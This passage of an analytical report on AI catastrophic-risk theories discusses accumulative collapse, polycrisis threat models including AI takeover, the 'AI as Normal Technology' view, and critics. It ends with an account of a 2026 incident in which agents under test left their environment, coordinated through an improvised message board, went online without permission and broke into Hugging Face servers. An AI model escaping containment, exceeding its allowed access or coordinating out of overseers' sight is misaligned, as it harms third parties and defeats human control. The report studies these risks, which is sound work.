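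The case for a large and harmful loss of human influence is much stronger than the case for a permanent one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the loss by measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. None of these measures would show whether people could take decisions back from AI. A government could find out more by making a benefits agency or a tax office work without its AI for a week each year and recording what the staff could no longer do.

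## The accumulation scenario: many smaller harms that end in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how AI could lead to existential catastrophe by causing many harms that are far from existential on their own, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs. Together, these harms weaken society until one more shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Markets, courts and ministries break down in this scenario, whereas in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, they keep running while people lose their say in them.

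She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. The competing decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes extinction or permanent decline in one abrupt event. The usual example is an AI with the goal of making paperclips that kills everyone because they might switch it off or because their bodies contain useful material. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks an existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history".

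The hypotheses also differ in how harm spreads. A superintelligence is a single source that can reach every system it needs. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few parts of society, and the disturbances make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. Others now use "accumulative" more loosely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), for example, applies it to the effects of daily conversations with chatbots, which need not end in collapse.

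### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do.

In the thought experiment, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, then use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves whether or not anyone is watching. Governments and companies routinely violate privacy and use AI to profile people unfairly.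 Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. The job and wealth figures are part of the scenario and are not forecasts.

Some of the harms reinforce themselves. Governments respond to protests against surveillance with more surveillance, and people who have been manipulated once are easier to manipulate again. The harms combine fully only when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets crash. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions are so volatile. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts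 grow into larger wars.

Simultaneous blackouts on three continents are an awkward choice of trigger. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but blackouts on that scale would be a disaster for a healthy one too. An ordinary storm would have illustrated the hypothesis better. She also calls the attack "orchestrated" without naming an attacker. If people planned it, the scenario depends on deliberate misuse as well as weak institutions. If an AI system planned it, the scenario depends on the kind of agent that the accumulative hypothesis was supposed not to require.

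### A model of stress and recovery

Kasirzadeh leaves the mathematics to future simulations. A very simple model makes the mechanism clearer, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented. Let *x* be the amount of stress on a society. Each year, institutions repair a fraction *r* of it and new shocks add *s*, so next year's stress is

*x*′ = (1 − *r*)*x* + *s*

and the society collapses if stress reaches 10. With *s* at 1 and *r* at 0.2, stress settles at 5, where the yearly repairs (0.2 × 5) exactly offset the new shocks. In general it settles at *s*/*r*.

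Now suppose AI raises *s* to 1.5, while distrust and overwork lower *r* to 0.125. Stress heads for 12. Starting from 5, it reaches 8.4 after five years and 9.9 after nine, and passes 10 in the tenth year, though no year added more than 1.5. Either change alone would have been survivable:

| Level at which stress settles | Normal repair (*r* = 0.2) | Slow repair (*r* = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal shocks (*s* = 1)** | 5 | 8 |
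| **Larger shocks (*s* = 1.5)** | 7.5 | 12 |

Larger shocks alone add 2.5 to the original level and slower repair alone adds 3, but together they add 7. In the model, the original society would recover from an extra shock of 4, which would take it from 5 to 9, but in the eighth year of the decline an extra shock of only 0.5 would be enough for collapse.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, built a more realistic model of historical states, in which factions choose between accepting the political order and rebelling. In the model, a little discontent is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. They had no precise data and tested the model by varying its assumptions. Their result therefore shows that a slow build-up can end suddenly, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

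The simple model leaves out how people respond when they notice the danger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both accounts, society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries but argues that the capacity for them wears out. Still, people's response could decide the outcome. In the model, stress passes 8 in the fifth year, and if that frightened people into restoring *r* to 0.2, stress would settle at 7.5 despite the larger shocks. Resistance could also add to the stress. Jedlička argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from people's reactions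 to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from AI itself.

### Polycrisis as a threat model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), divides the argument into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms, like the two changes in the table, will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The third is that the combined damage could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

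Bales assumes that, at least at first, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to keep up, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. The argument therefore starts as a sociotechnical account.

For the second claim, Bales relies mostly on harms that weaken society's ability to respond to other harms (*r* in the model). Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. A series of emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

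Bales then describes three ways a polycrisis could become existential. In one, a few people, companies or countries use AI to gain extreme power, and weakened institutions can't stop them. In another, competing groups hand their decisions to AI until nobody is in charge. This systemic disempowerment resembles what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a polycrisis makes it more likely because a divided society finds it harder to take decisions back from AI.

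The third is an AI takeover. Bales accepts that a polycrisis is not an independent reason to expect a takeover, but thinks it would make one easier. AI systems might already hold much of the power, and a society in crisis would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. An AI system would then need less capability to succeed. A weaker desire for power would also be enough to make it try, since trying would be less risky.

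Bales argues that this threat is plausible enough to deserve more study, but does not claim that it is likely or that it already justifies countermeasures. Because Bales concentrates on what could go wrong, an estimate of the probability of a polycrisis would also have to include effects that could reduce the risk. For instance, AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, and a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms.

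### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, had already complained that research on existential risk paid too much attention to spectacular events such as asteroid impacts and the arrival of a hostile superintelligence. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard. Buildings that fall down when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, and putting them in an earthquake zone creates exposure. Taken literally, the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability implies that halving vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard does. Reducing vulnerability may also help against hazards that nobody has thought of. But the three factors have no agreed units, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

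Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how people create them. Some come from a failure to act, such as not developing food sources that could survive a volcanic winter. Others come from careless action, such as building centralised electricity grids or relying on the same few crops worldwide. Governments maintain some on purpose, such as the option to launch nuclear missiles before an attack lands. Intelligence services also leave flaws in important software to use against rivals.

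In the stress model, a hazard adds to *s*, and vulnerability means a low *r* or a low threshold for collapse. Planners can reduce vulnerability without knowing what will cause the next failure, for example by stocking spare transformers or training people to run a grid by hand. Liu and colleagues suspect that slow, complex routes to disaster may be more likely than sudden ones, but they don't estimate the probability of either.

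### Collapse and disempowerment

In *Theories and Models*, Roman cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. A disempowered society need not have lost any complexity. Its tax offices and power stations still work, but they no longer serve the people who once controlled them.

The two are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" much as Kasirzadeh would, as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event. Its example is an AI-run economy in which people lose their jobs and can't afford to survive. This may not fit the definition, because such an economy could still function well.

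Collapse and a loss of human influence can have different warning signs, and some remedies for one could worsen the other. Blackouts, bank failures and riots can be early signs of collapse, but a society whose people are losing influence might have fewer of them than ever. Software that repairs a grid within seconds makes a collapse less likely, but it also reduces the utility's need for engineers. Training people to run the grid by hand helps with both problems.

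The three outcomes Bales describes are closer to disempowerment than to collapse, because each leaves some person or system in control. This also makes it easier to explain why they might last. A dictator or an AI system can suppress attempts at change, but after a collapse there may be nobody who wants to stop people from rebuilding.

### Could a collapse be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the failure to recover as a step that needs its own evidence. The stress model shows why, since reaching 10 doesn't make the collapse irreversible. If survivors brought *s* and *r* back to 1 and 0.2, stress would return to 5. A permanent collapse requires the further assumption that *s*/*r* stays at 10 or more, because the shocks never ease or because institutions never regain their ability to repair the damage.

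Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, pointing to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse could be global, in which case there might be no unaffected region to send help. But Covid is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since the world economy was growing again the following year.

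Many historical collapses were slower or milder than their reputations suggest. An essay in Aeon describes a Maya decline that lasted three centuries, with writing, trade and city life continuing until after the Spanish arrived. When Egypt's Old Kingdom collapsed, the tombs of people outside the elite became richer and more common. *Navigating polycrisis* suggests that some supposed collapses were ways of adapting.

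*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates from 16 regions as a rough index of population over 30,000 years. It identified 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years, although 29 lasted more than 500 years. Populations that had more frequent downturns were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. If the same holds today, smaller AI-related crises might strengthen society instead of weakening it.

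That comparison has limits. About 86% of downturns ended with the index still below its starting level, and a new downturn often interrupted the recovery. Even the region with the most frequent downturns had only two or three per thousand years, so prehistoric farmers could learn from one disaster long before the next. Kasirzadeh's crises all arrive within about fifteen years.

The best historical support for accumulation comes from the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States. If shocks vary randomly in the stress model, the correlation between one year's stress and the next is 1 − *r*, so slower recovery makes successive years more alike. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for rising correlation in data on eight centuries of tree-cutting for construction. They found that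 it rose for decades before four of five major transformations, with an estimated 0.4% probability that the pattern arose by chance. Drought alone doesn't explain the transformations, because these societies had withstood equally bad or worse harvests before.

Most of the transformations led to new settlements, beliefs and styles of building, and people carried on. The last, in the late 1200s, ended with all the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners region. It was also the only one without a clear warning sign. The farmers moved south, but people would have nowhere to move after a global collapse.

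Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for similar warnings, which may be difficult. In the model, the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.875. Detecting that change with reasonable confidence would take roughly two centuries of annual figures, but the society collapses in ten years. Regulators could do better by comparing many cities or industries at once.

Pessimists can point to the fall of Rome, whose effects, according to *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, lasted for centuries even though several later powers tried to build on what remained. It warns that global civilisation could fall much faster and be less able to recover. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of a book by the researcher Luke Kemp, also suggests that today's global system may be more vulnerable than it looks, and names inequality as a cause of fragility.

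A slow recovery is very different from no recovery. Luisa Rodriguez examines whether a collapse could spare many people but leave technology stagnant until humanity died out. For that to happen, every surviving group would have to keep failing to rebuild. If the chance of recovery were 5% per century, the chance of no recovery in 10,000 years would be about 0.6%. At 1% per century, it would be about 37%. So the argument that a collapse would be permanent depends on something keeping the chance of recovery very low for thousands of years, such as ruined farmland or a regime that prevents rebuilding.

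The wars at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario might do that kind of damage, but she does not show that they would. She also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The historical evidence supports the weaker version much better.

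## "AI as Normal Technology" and why critics stop short of existential risk

Many critics of AI would accept the weaker version of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and reject the stronger one. They expect companies and governments to do serious, widespread damage with AI, but they don't expect extinction or a permanent loss of human influence. The best-known statement of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

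Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades, with people deciding how to use them. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They reject the idea of AI as "akin to a separate species", which they think is shared by the technology's most enthusiastic promoters and those who fear it most.

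### Slow diffusion and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the methods that researchers invent, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. In safety-critical work this process can take decades, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to find. Their example is a sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors had already spotted the problem.

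Electricity took even longer. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Because those hours were so few, the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, even though it implies that people got about 25% more done while using AI.

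Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for human control on a distinction between capability and power. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that nobody could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capabilities grow but limit the power systems have, through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns, restricted access and reversible actions. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because reviewers would either stop scrutinizing decisions or lose out to less careful competitors. But they expect supervising AI to become a large part of most people's jobs.

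This works only if AI can't easily talk its supervisors out of intervening. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to bring humans close to the limit of forecasting ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that what makes human intelligence special is people's mastery of tools, including AI, not their biology. They add that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of computation. Their answer is reasonable for forecasting but less reassuring for persuasion, where a machine could hold millions of conversations and learn from all of them.

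### Accidents, arms races and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the companies that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect customers to avoid unreliable products and regulators to deal with what the market misses. They give three reasons why this might be too optimistic. Competition could push companies to take risks, and an AI agent could escape from even an obscure company and copy itself. A company could also be so powerful that "it might take down civilization with it", and they would rather prevent that concentration of power than rely on the company to be careful.

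Narayanan and Kapoor regard arms races between companies as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious and has done best. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But so few companies are not enough to show that safety is good for business, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media did not follow the same pattern. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, and regulators were slow to act. The harms in accounts of gradual disempowerment are more like those of social media than those of a car crash.

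Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race, since unsafe civilian AI would mostly hurt the country that used it. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but not unsafe nuclear power plants. This argument doesn't cover military AI, which their essay explicitly excludes. The exclusion matters a great deal because nuclear warning and command is where accident theory comes closest to explaining an existential catastrophe, and no regulator has authority over the competing states.

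"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish this. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement could rule it out.

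Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would put the famous paperclip-making AI in charge of anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before they trusted it with a factory. A deceptive system could avoid this by behaving well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect better AI to help people detect it.

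The asteroid comparison is only partly reassuring. Astronomers took the 2% chance of an impact seriously while they waited for better data, and they had seven years before it could happen. If a company releases an AI system before researchers have settled whether it is dangerous, someone has to decide how to handle a 2% risk.

Like Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor would shift attention from a sudden takeover to slower harms, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. But Kasirzadeh relies on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also consider such risks "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious". They give little support for "unlikely". Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and political upheaval but no permanent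 collapse.

### Resilience and its weak point

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and keep functioning. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement from a fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make those companies more powerful and leave many products dependent on the same models, with the same flaws.

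"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some of its proposals could backfire. Transparency rules and early warning systems should help whatever AI turns out to be. Openly available models would spread power more widely, but could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. Anyone who rates that danger higher than the paper does has a good reason to reject the proposal for open models.

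In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) developed the case against restrictions. Governments can track the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

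But Kapoor and Narayanan also write that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They blame much of this on American government, which has become bad at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies, all of which resilience requires. A sociotechnical account of catastrophe would predict trouble for the same reason, so their optimism depends on reforms that they admit have barely begun.

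### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the essay several times. In the 2025 guide, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean dull or predictable, and said they should have stressed that resilience is needed against diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. They also said that their economic argument, about obstacles to adoption, is largely separate from their safety argument, about whether people can control AI without having to align it.

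The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up that invitation to separate them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson accepted that AI was changing the labour market slowly but thought AI's risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, has also shifted. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the limits on its power lay outside the system. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the newer claim is easier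 to defend because it applies to fewer possible futures.

The largest revision came in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still thought the incidents supported their view that AI would misbehave visibly before it could do serious harm.

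Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They now wrote that institutions needed "serious reforms" to keep serving their purpose, and criticised both people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and those who treat existing institutions as fixed.

### Other critics

Critics who share this distrust of superintelligence disagree about much else. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the idea of a coming singularity to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. The historian Lee Vinsel, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), thinks people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But Watters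 (2026) rejects the label "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

Others are mainly concerned with who defines safety, and their arguments do not rule out extinction. Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use real failures to argue that the field's usual vocabulary leaves out many of the ways AI causes harm. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), object to letting technologists alone decide which risks count. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which connects the pursuit of human-level AI to ideologies with roots in eugenics.

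Alex Hanna and Emily Bender state the political objection in the title of a 2023 article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. A *Nature* editorial that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), made a similar case: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

Critics stop short of existential risk for different kinds of reasons. Some think that organisations will stay in charge of AI, or that societies will notice the harm and push back, and events can count for or against these claims. The preference for studying disasters that have already happened is methodological. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people and excuses companies is political, although it includes a factual claim that researchers can test.

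### Is AI still spreading slowly?

The economic evidence from 2026 mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In May they cited Thompson's observations that US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

Adoption has been much faster inside the companies that make AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. If so, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without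 that help. Salvaggio is sceptical, partly because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI is much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended research. They had agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. This is a fair test of the agents available by the summer of 2026, but it is weak evidence about later ones, and the researchers plan to repeat it as models improve.

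Diffusion is slow, then, but that protects people only from harms that require wide use. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Neither does an agent that escapes during a test. Slow diffusion is a better reason to doubt that people will soon become economically unnecessary, since hospitals, courts and tax offices would first have to learn to run without them. It would delay that outcome, perhaps by decades, but doesn't show whether it will eventually happen.

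### Do organisations stay in charge?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI largely because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this incentive is weaker than they thought, and they now accept this. Knight Capital also had a strong financial incentive to check its servers, but it failed to do so and lost $460 million.

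A deeper problem with using this argument against gradual disempowerment is that customers who would punish a company for an AI that loses their orders have no obvious reason to punish one whose AI works so well that nobody on the staff could still do the job. In the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, people give up control because AI is reliable, so the market would reward each step. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that companies will be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, but expect the added danger to restrain them. The danger may not restrain them if it falls mostly on other people or appears only after many companies have done the same thing.

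### Resistance and the "social singularity"

Jedlička gives the fullest account of the claim that societies will push back. The complaint about one-sided feedback is part of Jedlička's broader criticism that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the force that drives events and people as onlookers, a view known as technological determinism. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through.

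Several social processes could redirect a gradual slide. People act on what they believe about AI, even when they are wrong. If the public blames AI for layoffs that had some other cause, people will be just as angry as if AI had caused them. Organised movements can then form around these beliefs. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Many of the people losing work this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

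Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies and public debate. A permanent worldwide loss of influence would have to occur under all of these systems. Within each country, some people could grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others could rebel because they feel that AI is limiting their freedom.

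Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. This point could come before any such AI exists. A prediction of runaway progress might then be self-defeating, because its believers would prevent it from coming true.

This is a serious objection to any scenario that runs for decades without opposition, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. Jedlička's historical examples include the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, when English farm workers smashed threshing machines, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Workers then could also threaten to strike, which would achieve much less if AI did most of the work. The idea of a social singularity partly addresses this, since people who saw the change coming could resist while employers and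 governments still depended on them.

The societies in this report's other cases did not always correct problems they knew about. NASA kept flying the shuttle after its engineers noticed the damaged O-rings, and tribunals ruled against Robodebt for more than two years before the government gave up income averaging. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the public reaction to the 2026 incidents was fierce given how little damage the incidents did, but they leave open whether that reaction will change what companies do.

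Pushback could itself cause a catastrophe. Jedlička points out that the printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Conflict over AI could likewise turn violent, within countries or between them. In the stress model used to illustrate Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a frightened public could avert collapse by restoring normal repair after five years. But if the struggle over AI added 1 to the shocks each year, stress would pass 10 in the eighth year, two years earlier than if nobody had resisted. Resistance prevents collapse in the model only if it adds no more than 0.5 a year.

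Jedlička accepts that the worst outcomes remain possible. Suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. An AI takeover could happen regardless of public debate, and past escapes from technological traps may reflect luck, since only the societies that escaped are around to discuss them. Society could also follow a gradual-disempowerment scenario for years before unrest suddenly broke out. The critique makes a smooth decline into disempowerment less plausible, but some of the more turbulent alternatives are at least as dangerous.

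### Learning from disasters that ended

Accident researchers can study only disasters that left survivors, so the absence of existential catastrophes from their work is no evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that help under many different assumptions.

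But the same ignorance makes it hard to defend the word "unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome. If there were a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, the median future would still contain no such catastrophe, so their forecast could be right about that future in every detail and still leave out a risk that most people would want to know about.

Someone who studies bounded disasters can still recommend drastic measures. Perrow worked from past accidents and wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The policy a person recommends depends on how much harm they think is tolerable and whether restrictions would work, as well as how probable the worst case is.

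### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Claims about distraction resurfaced in 2026. In September, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public debate about AI, and argued that metaphors of rogue minds lead people to worry about the wrong things.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and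 Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed mainly in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely than existential ones throughout. In the first experiment, it even raised their rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18.

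One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average, so a single borderline result deserves little weight.

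The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people worry less about other problems. They can't show what happens to money, legislation or officials' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better test would track research budgets or parliamentary time over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank when work on extinction grew.

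The charge that such talk serves companies is harder to test. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's estimate of the company's accelerating progress came out. That gave Anthropic a motive to sound powerful, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the supposed link between extinction talk and investment, since ChatGPT may have increased both. It adds that AI companies often talk about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. Defenders of existential risk arguments also appeal to motives. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly "because people would like it to be true".

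The critics have a stronger argument about blame. A headline about a rogue AI draws attention away from the people who gave it access and chose not to watch it. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Liability would give companies a reason to control their agents even while researchers disagreed about whether an agent had developed its own goals.

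## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

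This incident can support both agent-centred and sociotechnical accounts, because the agents did things that OpenAI did not want and people at OpenAI had seen signs of it for nearly eight weeks. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that almost everything the public knows about the incident comes from the two companies and from investigators whom OpenAI let in. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, so parts of the story may change.

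### Eight weeks of warnings

The trouble started during training in May. OpenAI had meant to keep many of the agents offline and apart from one another, but some of their tasks required files they could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had been on the internet without permission, but nobody shut the work down.

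On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

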